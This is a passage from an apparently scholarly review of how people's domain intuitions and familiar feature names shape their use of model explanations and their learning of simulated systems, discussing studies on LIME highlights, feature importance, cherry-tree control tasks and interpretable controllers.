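An explanation is just as useless to a reader who knows everything relevant. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved this for an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often each outcome goes with each combination of features, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The explanation is a function of the features and the prediction, and the decision-maker already has both:

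```
best score with features, prediction and explanation
    = best score with features and prediction
```

Explanations can therefore help only people in between, who know something relevant but would not have made full use of it on their own.

Guo and colleagues applied this idea to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as closer reading.

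In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little beyond what people's own judgements already reflected, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a similar pattern for predictions, where models helped more when they supplied more of the information people weren't already using.

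### Relevance and mechanism

A reader with task intuitions can compare an explanation with what they already believe. Chen and colleagues name two kinds of intuition that make this possible. Intuitions about relevance concern whether the model uses the right information. For example, a reader may think that a defendant's race should play no part in predicting reoffending. Intuitions about mechanism concern whether the model uses the information in the right way. A reader who believes that education makes reoffending less likely will distrust a model that treats a degree as increasing the risk.

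These categories fit the earlier examples. The social workers who could not see what food aid had to do with a child's risk were questioning its relevance. The asthma branch of the pneumonia tree uses a relevant feature, but the direction looks wrong, so it conflicts with an intuition about mechanism. The position gain in cart-pole conflicts with the same kind of intuition, but in that case the intuition is mistaken. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that an explanation can help if the intuitions it brings to mind relate to the model's errors.

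Intuitions about relevance can mislead too. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" signals that a review is fake, though most people would call the word irrelevant. Paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay are less likely to mention details such as a street or neighbourhood. Someone who works this out has learned something new about f, which Chen and colleagues call expanding human intuitions. But getting from the highlighted word to the reason takes some knowledge of how people write and lie.

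Designers can also fit explanations to a reader's intuitions. In the interface described in *Selective Explanations* (2023), people first say which highlighted words should count in judging a film review. The program then greys out the words it predicts they would consider irrelevant. This may make explanations easier to read, but those words may also signal an error, which readers who skip them could miss.

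### Predicting income with and without labels

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 adults in the United States. Each participant judged whether the people in eight profiles earned more or less than $50,000 a year. For 136 participants, the profiles gave the person's education and age. The other 106 saw anonymised features, so a 25-year-old with a master's degree appeared as "feature A: 0.85, feature B: 0.13".

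Every profile came with a prediction and the feature it was supposedly based on. The researchers had made up both, which let them choose whether each one agreed with two common intuitions. The relevance intuition was that education matters more than age, and the mechanism intuition was that income rises with both. Of the participants who saw the labels, 70 held both intuitions, according to questions they answered beforehand. Every profile described either a young person with a master's degree or someone in their late forties with only a middle-school education, so age and education always suggested opposite predictions.

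Participants who saw anonymised features agreed with 70.64% of the model's predictions, while those who saw the real labels agreed with 54.32%. Chen and colleagues concluded that people without strong intuitions tend to rely on the model.

The agreement rates that an appendix lists for the anonymised group are almost certainly standard deviations printed by mistake, so their average of only 45% probably doesn't contradict the higher figure. The appendix gives 40.75% for one profile. If 84 of the 106 people agreed with that prediction, the agreement rate would be 79.2% and the standard deviation of their yes-or-no answers would be 0.4075. Converting all eight entries in this way gives a whole number of people each time and an average agreement rate of 70.64%.

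The table below uses the converted figures for the anonymised group. It describes profiles of young people with a master's degree, but each percentage also includes the opposite profile, an older person with little schooling.

| Predicted income | Feature named in the explanation | Fit with the intuitions | Agreement with labels (the 70 who held both intuitions) | Agreement with anonymised features |
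|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Education | Fits both | 90.71% | 75% |
| High | Age | Fits neither | 83.57% | 63% |
| Low | Age | Conflicts on relevance | 25.00% | 80% |
| Low | Education | Conflicts on mechanism | 22.14% | 65% |

The clearest comparison is between the two rows with a high predicted income. Their predictions are the same, so the 7-point difference among people who saw the labels must come from the explanation. The much lower figures for the other two rows are weak evidence about explanations because, as Chen and colleagues point out, someone who expects a young person with a master's degree to earn well would reject a prediction of low income even without reading the explanation.

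The overall comparison between the two groups depends heavily on the choice of profiles. Six of the eight conflicted with at least one intuition, and in four of them the prediction was the opposite of what most people would expect. The 70 people who saw labels and held both intuitions agreed with the expected predictions more often than the anonymised group did, and with the unexpected ones far less often, so labels made people more selective rather than generally more sceptical. At these rates, those 70 people would have agreed more often overall than the anonymised group if at least three-quarters of the predictions had been expected.

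The converted figures also suggest that people with anonymised features still had expectations. They agreed 78% of the time when the value of the named feature and the income were both high or both low, but only 64% when one was high and the other low. Many of them apparently assumed that more of an unknown quantity meant more money. Between the two rows with a high predicted income, their agreement fell by 13 points, even more than in the group with labels. The 7-point difference in that group may therefore come partly from this general assumption rather than entirely from knowledge about education and age.

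The groups also differed in other ways. The instructions for the anonymised group said that a neural network had combined many inputs into features A and B, which may have made the model seem more sophisticated. Only the group with labels answered questions about their intuitions beforehand, which may have made them more alert to conflicts.

The made-up predictions had no correct answers, so the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy and can't show whether the anonymised group relied on the model too much. According to the theory, people with no intuitions should accept every prediction as long as the model does better than chance, so 70.64% agreement could even be too low. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. Experiments on learning to control a simulated system can instead measure how well people perform with familiar and with hidden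 labels.

### What readers add to an explanation

When the features have familiar names, people also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the United Kingdom explanations of models that estimate the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were small decision trees and logistic regressions, which are linear models whose output is converted into a probability. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning.

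Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about information in the explanation ("explicated") and the other was about information missing from it ("unspecified"), so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Explicated information | Unspecified information | Correct on explicated information |
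|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How the prediction for one person changes as two features vary | Whether those two features matter most | 85% |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each feature overall | Whether a feature raises or lowers a person's risk | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A change in features that would alter one person's result | Whether the changed features matter most | 53% |
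| The model itself | The full formula or tree | The combined impact of features | 50% |

People did much worse on unspecified information. Their best score was 39%, for counterfactuals, and guessing among the three answers would give 33%. On average they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. Those who did well on explicated information were no better at recognising what was missing. Participants found feature importance and decision surfaces the easiest to understand, but were especially likely to infer too much from them.

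One statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the model's prediction of their diabetes risk. The participants had only a chart of feature importance, which shows how much each feature matters but not in which direction. Many people know that diabetes is more common among people with a high BMI, so participants may have used this knowledge to guess the direction. Their guess might have been right about the model, but the chart gave them no evidence for it.

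Because all the features had familiar labels, the study can't show how much of the over-interpretation came from domain knowledge. Some people might also have assumed a direction for a feature labelled only "feature A", as people seem to have done in the income experiment. Xuan and colleagues suspect confirmation bias in some of the other errors, such as assuming that the two features shown on a decision surface were the most important.

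For feature importance and for the model itself, people who wrongly accepted or rejected a statement about unspecified information were more confident than those who answered "cannot infer". This is worrying if they would act on their conclusions. But people may choose "cannot infer" because they feel unsure, which would produce the same pattern.

Participants made these errors even with small models. They noticed missing information less often with decision trees than with logistic regression, although they understood the information shown about equally well with both. They also tended to assume that the feature at the top of a tree was the most important, which is not always true.

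Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing everything an explanation leaves out would be practical. They suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a decision surface with a chart of feature importance, but they did not test this.

### Explanations that include real outcomes

Chen and colleagues suggest adding error rates to explanations, such as a note that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on the word "Chicago". This figure comes from comparing predictions with correct answers, so it contains information about z, and the second theorem no longer applies.

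Even an alien that doesn't know what basketball is could use the explanation. Suppose it has to sort 100 articles into sports and other topics, and the model gets 80 of them right, but only 3 of the 10 in which "basketball" is highlighted. If the alien reverses the model's answer for those 10, it gets 7 of them right and 84 overall. If the model had been right about 6 of the 10, reversing its answers would have made the result worse, and the alien could only have passed those doubtful articles to someone else. With more than two topics, the alien could know that a label was probably wrong but not which label was right.

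*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this kind of information with 225 people. The tasks were spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Participants who had help from an AI were told that it was 90% accurate. On 10 of the 30 items, some of them also saw a note giving the AI's much lower accuracy on items of that type.

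The notes could improve accuracy because people corrected the AI on items with a note and relied on it more for items without one. Relying on it more takes no domain knowledge, but correcting it usually does. Cabrera and colleagues found that the benefit depended partly on whether people could give the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong.

Similar past cases can also reveal errors if they come with their real outcomes. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while judging either a person's income from census data or a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone first made 16 decisions alone, then repeated them with an AI's predictions, half with feature weights from LIME and half with two similar past cases. Each past case showed both the AI's prediction and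 the correct answer. The AI was right on 62.5% of the 16 cases.

| Task | Accuracy without AI | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Feature weights made people follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong. When people were shown similar cases, they did better than either they or the AI did alone, because the AI's results on those cases helped them spot its mistakes. In the published counts, when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly in 20 of 23 decisions if it had also been wrong about both similar cases, but in only 9 of 33 if it had been right about both.

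Readers can notice that the AI had failed twice without domain knowledge, but they need it to judge whether a past case is similar. Participants made that judgment using their own ideas about working hours, education and career stage. Copying the outcome of the most similar case would have given only 63% accuracy for income and 60% for profession, so they must have done more than that. However, the sample was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning.

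In the recordings, people used intuitions about features, but also about the outcome. One participant overrode a prediction because they knew that some truck drivers earn a lot. Others used intuitions about the limits of AI, such as its trouble with unusual cases. These intuitions reflect knowledge of models rather than of the domain.

Real outcomes can also correct a mistaken intuition. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words that predict the opposite of what people expect. In reviews of car parts, "fit" predicts a complaint, because buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. "Problems" predicts praise, as in "no more problems". To find such words, the researchers used a language model to estimate which sentiment people would expect. Its estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's own judgements, so researchers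 may be able to measure some intuitions without a survey.

They then asked 300 people whether such words pointed to positive or negative reviews. Without help, people were right half the time, the same as chance. They did significantly better with a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive or negative. The chart comes from real reviews, not from the model, and someone who knew no English could read the answer from it.

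People who saw only the chart did not find it especially understandable, helpful or trustworthy, and they struggled to think of sentences in which the word would have that meaning. Combining the chart with example reviews or typical phrases worked best. The reviews and phrases helped people see why "problems" could be a good sign, but only because they already knew the language.

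## Do familiar labels help people learn to control a simple system?

Psychologists have studied the effect of labels in experiments that, unlike the income experiment, have correct answers. Participants experiment on a simulated system, say how they think it works and then try to steer it to a target. The researchers change the names of the variables but keep the equations the same.

In several of these experiments, people learned less when the variables had familiar names. Researchers call this the semantic effect, a term the psychologist Jens Beckmann used in a 1994 book. In other experiments, familiar names or background knowledge helped a great deal.

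### A cherry tree and a machine

In *The benefit of being naïve and knowing it*, Beckmann and Goode (2013) gave 80 psychology students in Sydney a system with three inputs and three outputs. At each step, the student set the inputs with sliders and watched the outputs change on a graph. Any input could affect any output, and each output could also depend on its own previous value. Of these 12 possible links, six existed.

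One group of students saw a cherry tree. Its inputs were light, water and temperature, and its outputs were cherries, leaves and beetles. Another group saw a machine with controls A, B and C and displays X, Y and Z. Two other groups saw mixtures of the tree and the machine.

The system's equations were linear. An invented equation for one output shows what the task demands:

```
next cherries = 0.9 × cherries + 2 × light − 2 × temperature
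```

Suppose the tree has 100 cherries. With all inputs at zero, the number falls to 90 by itself. With only light at 10, it rises to 110, which is 20 more than without light. A student who had skipped the first test would compare 110 with 100 and conclude that light adds only 10 cherries, half its real effect. With light and temperature both at 10, the number is 90 again, so neither input seems to do anything. A careful student therefore leaves everything at zero once and then changes one input at a time. Beckmann and Goode point out that four such steps are enough to identify the whole system.

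The students had 21 steps to explore without a target. Before the first step and after every later one, they recorded which links they believed existed, and the computer drew these as a diagram. They then received target values for the three outputs and had seven steps to reach and hold them.

The knowledge score is the share of real links a student found minus the share of false links the student included. Someone who marks four of the six real links and two of the six false ones scores 4/6 − 2/6 ≈ 0.33. Guessing gives a score of about zero. The control error measures how far the student's inputs were from the best possible ones, so lower is better. For comparison, Beckmann and Goode generated random answers by computer.

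| | Cherry tree | Machine | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions before the first step (out of 12) | 5.75 | 2.05 | 7.25 |
| Accuracy of those assumptions | −0.008 | −0.016 | −0.008 |
| Steps that changed at most one input (out of 21) | 9.55 | 12.43 | – |
| Final knowledge | 0.041 | 0.328 | 0.008 |
| Control error | 40.05 | 31.07 | 53.26 |

After 21 steps, the students with the cherry tree did no better than random answers when identifying its links. The students with the machine had learned something about its links, but far from everything.

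The accuracy of the students' first assumptions was almost exactly zero, meaning they were right and wrong about equally often. If the simulated tree had behaved unlike a real one, most of these assumptions would have been wrong and accuracy would have been well below zero. So the system was not counterintuitive, but students who made several assumptions usually still had some wrong ones to discard.

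The cherry tree group steered better than random inputs would have, despite knowing almost nothing about the links. Beckmann and Goode attribute this to simple correction, in which a student who sees one setting move an output away from its target tries the opposite next time. The machine group was the only one in which students who knew more also steered clearly better. Controlling a system successfully is therefore weak evidence that a person understands it.

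### Untested assumptions or premature goals

One explanation for why familiar names get in the way is that they bring to mind assumptions that people then fail to test. A student who already pictures many links has to find out which ones to remove. Beckmann suggested in 1994 that this is harder than adding links one by one to an empty picture. People also tend to look for evidence that confirms what they believe.

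The rival explanation is that familiar names distract people by suggesting goals. A student may try to grow more cherries and get rid of the beetles instead of finding out how the tree works. A neutral label such as "display X" rarely suggests a goal.

The mixed versions allowed Beckmann and Goode to test the second explanation. If goals are to blame, familiar names should do their harm on the outputs, because those are what people want to change. These are the final knowledge scores of all four groups:

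| | Familiar outputs | Neutral outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 0.041 | 0.173 |
| Neutral inputs | 0.230 | 0.328 |

The students with familiar outputs averaged about 0.14 and those with neutral outputs about 0.25. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so Beckmann and Goode did not count it as support for the goal explanation. They found no significant difference in control either.

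This is weak evidence against the goal explanation. The difference in knowledge was in the direction that explanation predicts, and the study was too small to reliably detect effects below medium size. Beckmann and Goode also concede that their students may never have pursued goals of their own. People chasing targets would probably have changed several inputs at once, but the two mixed groups experimented about equally systematically. The study therefore doesn't show whether goals would have done harm if students had pursued them.

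Goals do seem to interfere when the experimenter sets them. Burns and Vollmeyer found in 2002 that people solved such problems more accurately without a specific goal. *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* reports the same result for people who operated the system and for people who only watched. *Goal Specificity in Hypothesis Testing and Problem Solving* suggests that this happens because people without a target are more likely to look for the rules, while people with one work on closing the gap between the present state and the target.

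The evidence for untested assumptions is more consistent. Across the four groups, knowledge falls in exactly the order in which the number of assumptions rises:

| Inputs | Outputs | Assumptions before the first step | Final knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 2.05 | 0.328 |
| Neutral | Familiar | 2.85 | 0.230 |
| Familiar | Neutral | 4.74 | 0.173 |
| Familiar | Familiar | 5.75 | 0.041 |

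Most students had either very few assumptions or very many. The 27 students with six or more learned less about the system, controlled it less well and experimented less systematically than the other 53. These 27 included 11 of the 20 students with the cherry tree but only 3 of the 21 with the machine.

However, the students chose how many assumptions to enter, and those who entered many may also have been hastier or less interested, whatever labels they saw. According to Beckmann and Goode, assumptions lead to unsystematic experiments, which lead to poor knowledge, which leads to poor control. If so, assumptions should normally have a weaker effect on control than on knowledge. But the split between many and few assumptions accounts for 24% of the variation in control and only 7% of the variation in knowledge, so the two groups probably differed in some other way too.

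Beckmann and Goode were more confident and proposed renaming the semantic effect the "presumption effect". Their finding that names affect learning doesn't depend on this explanation, because they assigned the names at random. They also stressed that assumptions do no harm if people test them, and recommended teaching people to state their assumptions and check them one at a time.

### Starting with every link or with none

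If assumptions are the problem, changing what people assume at the start should change what they learn. Beckmann, Birney and Goode (2017), in *Beyond Psychometrics*, tried this with 240 students at two Australian universities. Half saw the cherry tree and half saw a "black box" with neutral names. Within each half, some students were told to assume that no links existed and find the ones that did, while the others were told to assume that all 12 existed and find the ones that didn't. Students told to assume no links started with a diagram of dotted arrows, which marked the links as merely possible, and those told to assume all 12 started with solid arrows.

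This time the students had 14 steps to explore. The control score runs from 0 for the worst possible inputs to 1 for the best. The last column gives the share of students who at least once left all inputs at zero and then changed each one separately.

| Names | Starting assumption | Final knowledge | Control | Fully systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No links | 0.57 | 0.65 | 46% |
| Neutral | All links | 0.41 | 0.60 | 32% |
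| Cherry tree | No links | 0.20 | 0.55 | 19% |
| Cherry tree | All links | 0.33 | 0.59 | 21% |

Neither starting assumption was better overall. Starting with the assumption that every link existed helped students given familiar labels and hurt those given neutral ones, both in their knowledge of the system and in their control of it.

Beckmann and colleagues explain this by the effort of setting beliefs aside. A student who sees "water" and "leaves" can't easily pretend the two are unconnected. The diagrams from the first step support this explanation. Among students who had to start with no links, those with the cherry tree were more likely to mark a link as real when they weren't sure. On a scale where 0 means never and 1 means always, they scored 0.35, against 0.17 for those with neutral names. Students told to assume every link don't have to suppress any beliefs. Students with neutral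 names have no beliefs to suppress in the first place, so imagining 12 links only adds work.

The benefit for the cherry tree group can't have come from better experiments, because the instruction hardly changed how systematically these students experimented. They may have read the same evidence more critically when their task was to delete links, but the study didn't test this.

Both cherry tree groups learned less than either neutral group. The names accounted for 11% of the variation in knowledge, and the interaction between names and instructions accounted for 5%. The students' prior beliefs about the tree were again correct about as often as they were wrong.

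The procedure may have exaggerated the gap. Only the students with the cherry tree had to write down their expectations before they started, and writing down a belief could make it harder to give up. The 2013 study doesn't have this problem, because students in all its groups recorded their assumptions first.

### Names that suggest the right answer

The names in the cherry tree suggest about as many false links as true ones. Names that suggest mostly true links give people an advantage at first. In another part of Burns and Vollmeyer's work, described by Beckmann and Goode, one group saw helpful names, such as "hot water" for an input that raised "temperature", and a second group saw unhelpful ones, such as "lime" for an input that raised "oxygenation". The group with helpful names started well ahead but did not ultimately gain more knowledge than the other.

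*Unraveling the influence of domain knowledge during simulation-based inquiry learning* (Lazonder, Wilhelm and van Lieburg, 2008) supports the opposing view. The researchers gave each of 57 first-year students in the Netherlands one of three tasks with the same underlying rules.

In the first task, students investigated how training, smoking, food and an invented substance called Xelam affected a runner's time over 10,000 metres. Giving up smoking, for example, made the runner four minutes faster. Xelam made an untrained runner four minutes slower, had no effect on one who trained once a week, and made one who trained three times a week three minutes faster.

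The second task replaced these factors with a musical instrument, a piece of cutlery, a flower and an item of clothing, which together produced a score in points. These items are familiar, but knowing what a fork is doesn't help predict how many points it earns. The third task used coloured shapes.

At the end, students scored one point for each factor they recognised as having an effect, two if they also gave the right direction, and three if they gave the right size as well. The table also shows how often they ran an experiment without making a prediction, and how many of their predictions included the size of an effect.

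| Task | Final score (out of 12) | Experiments without a prediction | Predictions that included a size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 9.56 | 12% | 14% |
| Everyday objects | 7.37 | 47% | 36% |
| Coloured shapes | 9.05 | 41% | 55% |

Students with the running task scored significantly higher than those with everyday objects. Lazonder and colleagues concluded that knowing what the variables are hardly helps people unless they also have some idea of how the variables are related.

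Beckmann and Goode interpret the same numbers in the opposite way. They argue that the running group began with six points' worth of knowledge and so gained only 3.56, while the group with shapes began with none and gained 9.05. On this view, familiar names hindered learning, and Lazonder and colleagues were wrong to compare only final scores.

One weakness of this reply is that the six-point start is an inference, since nobody measured the students' starting knowledge on the 12-point scale. They answered ten separate questions about training, smoking and food, and the running group got about nine right. If they knew the direction of three effects, they would score two points for each, or six in total.

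If the inference is right, the running group could gain at most six points. Its gain of 3.56 points was then 59% of what was available, compared with 75% for the 9.05 points gained by the group with shapes, so the gap is much smaller as a share of available points than in raw points. The points still available to the running group were also the harder ones, for the exact sizes of three effects and everything about Xelam. Much of what the group with shapes gained was knowledge of directions, which the running group already had.

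The final scores don't show that familiar names help more than neutral ones either. Lazonder and colleagues did not report a test comparing the running task with the shapes, and the half-point difference is far too small to rule out chance with groups of 18 and 19 students. The students with shapes scored about as well even though they had to discover everything.

The students' predictions suggest how those with shapes caught up. In the running task, 80% of predictions concerned only the direction of an effect, for instance that more training makes a runner faster. Most students already believed this, so confirming it taught them little. Those with shapes more often predicted an exact difference in points and checked it. Beckmann and Goode therefore have a point, though a different one from what their figures for gains seem to show. People who think they know a system may test easier predictions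 about it.

Scores were lowest with the everyday objects. The experimenters noticed during the sessions that many students decided the points stood for money or weight and guessed the remaining effects from that. The points were arbitrary, so these guesses could only mislead them. The theory of untested assumptions predicts this result for familiar words that don't reflect true relations. But the evidence is weak, because nobody recorded the guesses systematically and the difference from the shapes just missed statistical significance.

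People learn more when they receive correct information about the relations. In *Offering and discovering domain information in simulation-based inquiry learning*, Lazonder, Hagemans and de Jong gave 55 students a task in a domain they didn't know. Students who could read about the domain beforehand tested more hypotheses and learned more than those who couldn't.

Research on logical reasoning supports the same distinction. Lazonder and colleagues recount that people solved a well-known rule-testing puzzle more easily when it was about postage on envelopes instead of abstract symbols. Americans who didn't know the postal regulation behind the puzzle didn't have this advantage, although they knew what stamps and envelopes were. The advantage could return when experimenters explained the reason for the rule.

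### Knowing how a device is connected

Two older studies separate knowledge of relations from familiar names even more clearly. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) built a control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash.

Half the participants first learned that the panel supposedly belonged to the spaceship in *Star Trek*, and that the flashing light meant the ship's weapon, a phaser, had fired. A diagram of the inside showed power flowing from the ship to a booster, then to two stores of energy, and from one of these to the phaser. The selector determined which store supplied the power, and each store had its own firing button. The other participants learned only which controls to operate.

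In the first experiment, 40 people learned ten procedures, eight of them for dealing with faults. Those who knew the diagram needed an average of 194 seconds per procedure, compared with 270 for the others. A week later, they got 78% of the tests right, compared with 71% for the others. Some procedures contained unnecessary steps, and after a week people who knew the diagram left these out in 48% of the cases where they could, compared with 16% for the others. However, the diagram took 19 minutes to learn and saved less than 13 minutes of training.

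The second experiment resembled the cherry tree task more closely, because ten people had to work out how to operate the panel. The five who knew the diagram took 7.4 actions on average to find a working procedure, and the shortest possible one took 7. Four of the other five started with a different procedure that required only 5 actions, but they needed 26 on average to find it. When faults appeared, the group without the diagram initially tried 23.1 actions per fault, compared with 9.2 for the group that knew it. By its third round, the group without the diagram needed only 8.2, so trial and error eventually led to equally good procedures.

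Knowing the diagram also caused one kind of mistake. In the first experiment, people who knew the diagram were more likely to decide that the device was broken without pressing the firing button. They did this about 49 times, compared with about 15 times in slightly more attempts by the other group. The people who knew the diagram apparently drew a conclusion from the lights without testing it, much like the students with the cherry tree. Kieras and Bovair conclude that knowledge of a device can impair some aspects of performance.

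The diagram came with an entertaining story, which might have helped by itself. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) describes a further experiment that tested the two separately. Some of the 30 participants learned how the controls connected to the parts, but without the story and with neutral names such as "pulser" instead of "phaser". Others read about spaceships, antimatter and the physics of phasers, but nothing about the controls. The table shows the average number of actions people tried before they had dealt with each situation.

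| | With the story | Without the story |
|---|---|---|
| With the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Without the connections | 17.7 | 24.3 |

People who knew the connections needed less than a third as many actions as those who didn't. The story made no significant difference. It may have helped a little when people knew nothing else, but a small effect would have been hard to detect because the two groups without the connections had only five members each.

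Kieras had in effect given people the diagram that the students with the cherry tree had to discover. Once people had it, the labels "phaser" and "pulser" worked equally well. Familiar names may therefore matter mainly while people are still working out how a system is connected.

### Hidden and swapped meanings in a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, studied pictures instead of words. In their game, the player has to take a key to a door while climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. Players were not told the goal. Each version had 120 players, recruited online, and all the versions below had the same layout and rules.

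In one version, plain blocks of colour replaced the objects. Another used misleading pictures, with coins and ice cream standing for the enemy and the spikes, fire for the ladders, and spikes and enemies for the key and the door.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
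| Swapped pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |

Hiding the meaning of the objects added 2.5 minutes to players' time, and giving the objects the wrong meaning added another 1.8 minutes. The original pictures helped partly by showing players what to do first. Nearly all the players who saw those pictures reached the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 who saw plain blocks did.

The blocks might also have made the game harder to see. Dubey and colleagues checked this by training a computer program on a simpler game, both with ordinary pictures and with plain blocks. The program learned by trial and error and had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. It needed about the same number of steps for both versions, so players probably struggled with the blocks because they lacked familiar meanings.

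Players of the version with plain blocks could still see that some things stood out from the background, and they went to investigate them. When Dubey and colleagues covered the platforms with coloured blocks, most of which did nothing, the average time rose to 7.7 minutes. When they hid all the visual cues they had studied, it rose to 20 minutes. People therefore still bring prior knowledge to a task with neutral labels, as the guesses about "feature A" in the income experiment also suggest.

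Correct knowledge can also hurt performance in a game. In one very simple game, a robot stood near a princess, and rewards lay hidden elsewhere. All 30 players took the princess for the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. This looks like the premature goal pursuit that Beckmann and Goode looked for in their own students but did not find. A princess may suggest a goal more strongly than a crop of cherries does, and nobody had asked these players to explore first.

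### Why the results point in opposite directions

The most obvious difference between the tasks is whether the names or pictures suggest true relations. The pictures in the original video game and the diagram of the control panel do. The swapped pictures suggest false relations, and in the task with cutlery and flowers there are no true relations to suggest. Dubey and colleagues provide the best evidence that this matters, because they compared true, absent and false meanings in the same game. People performed best with true meanings, worse with none and worst with false ones.

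However, the accuracy of students' assumptions can't fully explain the cherry tree results. Their assumptions about the tree were right as often as wrong, so the benefits and harm should have roughly cancelled out. They did at the start, when both groups' assumptions had an accuracy of about zero. The students with the cherry tree fell behind only afterwards, so the names must have affected how they learned as well as what they first believed.

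One likely reason is that a good guess helps more in some tasks than in others. A student can identify the cherry tree's links in four steps without knowing anything about trees, so even correct beliefs save very little work. A game has thousands of possible states, and a player who recognises a key can ignore most of them. The control panel falls between the two. Prior knowledge should help most when people can't try everything, and assumptions should do the most harm when a few careful tests would have given the answer.

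The tasks also differ in how quickly they expose a mistake. A player who mistakes a spike for treasure dies at once and knows which belief was wrong. A student who changes light, water and temperature together sees a result that fits many explanations, including the one they already favour. The cherry tree's outputs also change on their own, which makes it even easier to see support for a false belief.

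Finally, the researchers measured different things. Finishing a game or making a light flash requires only one route that works. The score for the cherry tree depends on all 12 possible links, including those a student would never need for reaching a target. This difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because the students with the cherry tree were also worse at reaching targets.

None of these studies varied the differences one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. It would help to repeat the cherry tree experiment with two sets of names, one suggesting only true links and the other only false ones. Burns and Vollmeyer's helpful names come closest to the first set.

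All these tasks also differ from reading an interpretable model in that the students had to discover the links by experiment, whereas a formula or a small decision tree shows them to the reader. Poor experiments therefore can't mislead the reader, but the reader may never receive the feedback that corrects a false belief. For example, someone who reverses the position gain of the cart-pole controller may discover the mistake only by running it.

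## How have interpretable models and controllers been tested on people?

In most user studies of small models and controllers, participants see a finished model and predict what it will do with a given input. This tests simulatability, and participants can succeed without knowing what any of the model's numbers measure. Some researchers instead state the relevant domain facts in their questions. Others choose a domain familiar to everyone, or invent one so that no participant has prior knowledge of it.

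### Tracing a controller by hand

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three cart-pole controllers in an online questionnaire:

- a decision tree
- a decision list, which is a chain of if–then rules where the first rule that applies decides the action
- a neural network, heavily simplified so that people could do the sums by hand

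For each controller, participants received five states of the cart and pole and worked out what the controller would do. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7. Silva and colleagues also timed them.

Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The test statistic for the times was 26 out of a possible 30 for 15 people and three controllers, so the order from fastest to slowest must have been nearly the same for everyone. When participants later saw the network in its original form, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

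The sample was small, but the effect was large enough to show that people find some controllers much easier to trace than others. Tracing required no knowledge of physics, since "x3 > 0.05" is as easy to check as "pole angle > 0.05". Someone who has traced five states can therefore honestly agree with the statement "I understand the behavior represented within the model" without knowing why the controller keeps the pole up.

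Silva and colleagues reported the ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct. They also didn't ask participants which controller would balance the pole for longer, a question that takes some understanding of the task to answer. In their simulations, the tree averaged 499.5 points out of 500 and the list 414.4.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested 50 people on a decision tree that plays the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* using features with no established meaning. A neural network reduces the images from the game to 16 numbers, called F1 to F16, and the tree tests only these. In one of the paper's examples, F13 is 6.81, above its threshold of 0.81; F7 is 0.00, below its threshold of 1.97; and F11 is 11.71, below its threshold of 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7.

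In four trials, participants saw states of the game together with the tree and worked out the tree's action. Many people know that Pac-Man has to eat pellets and avoid ghosts, but this can't help them trace a tree that mentions neither. This knowledge could still affect their other task, rating their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The middle rating is described partly as "the model's decisions sometimes make sense, sometimes not". Participants could judge that only from the picture of the game, because F13 doesn't indicate which moves are sensible.

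Qian and colleagues also built moon-landing controllers, for use in simulation, whose features are physical quantities such as velocity and angle. They point out that people can read these controllers directly in physical terms. But their user study covered only *Ms. Pac-Man*, so it can't show how much such features help readers. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes the same kind of test for Atari games, in which people infer an action from the controller and rate their trust after watching clips.

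### Questions that state the physics

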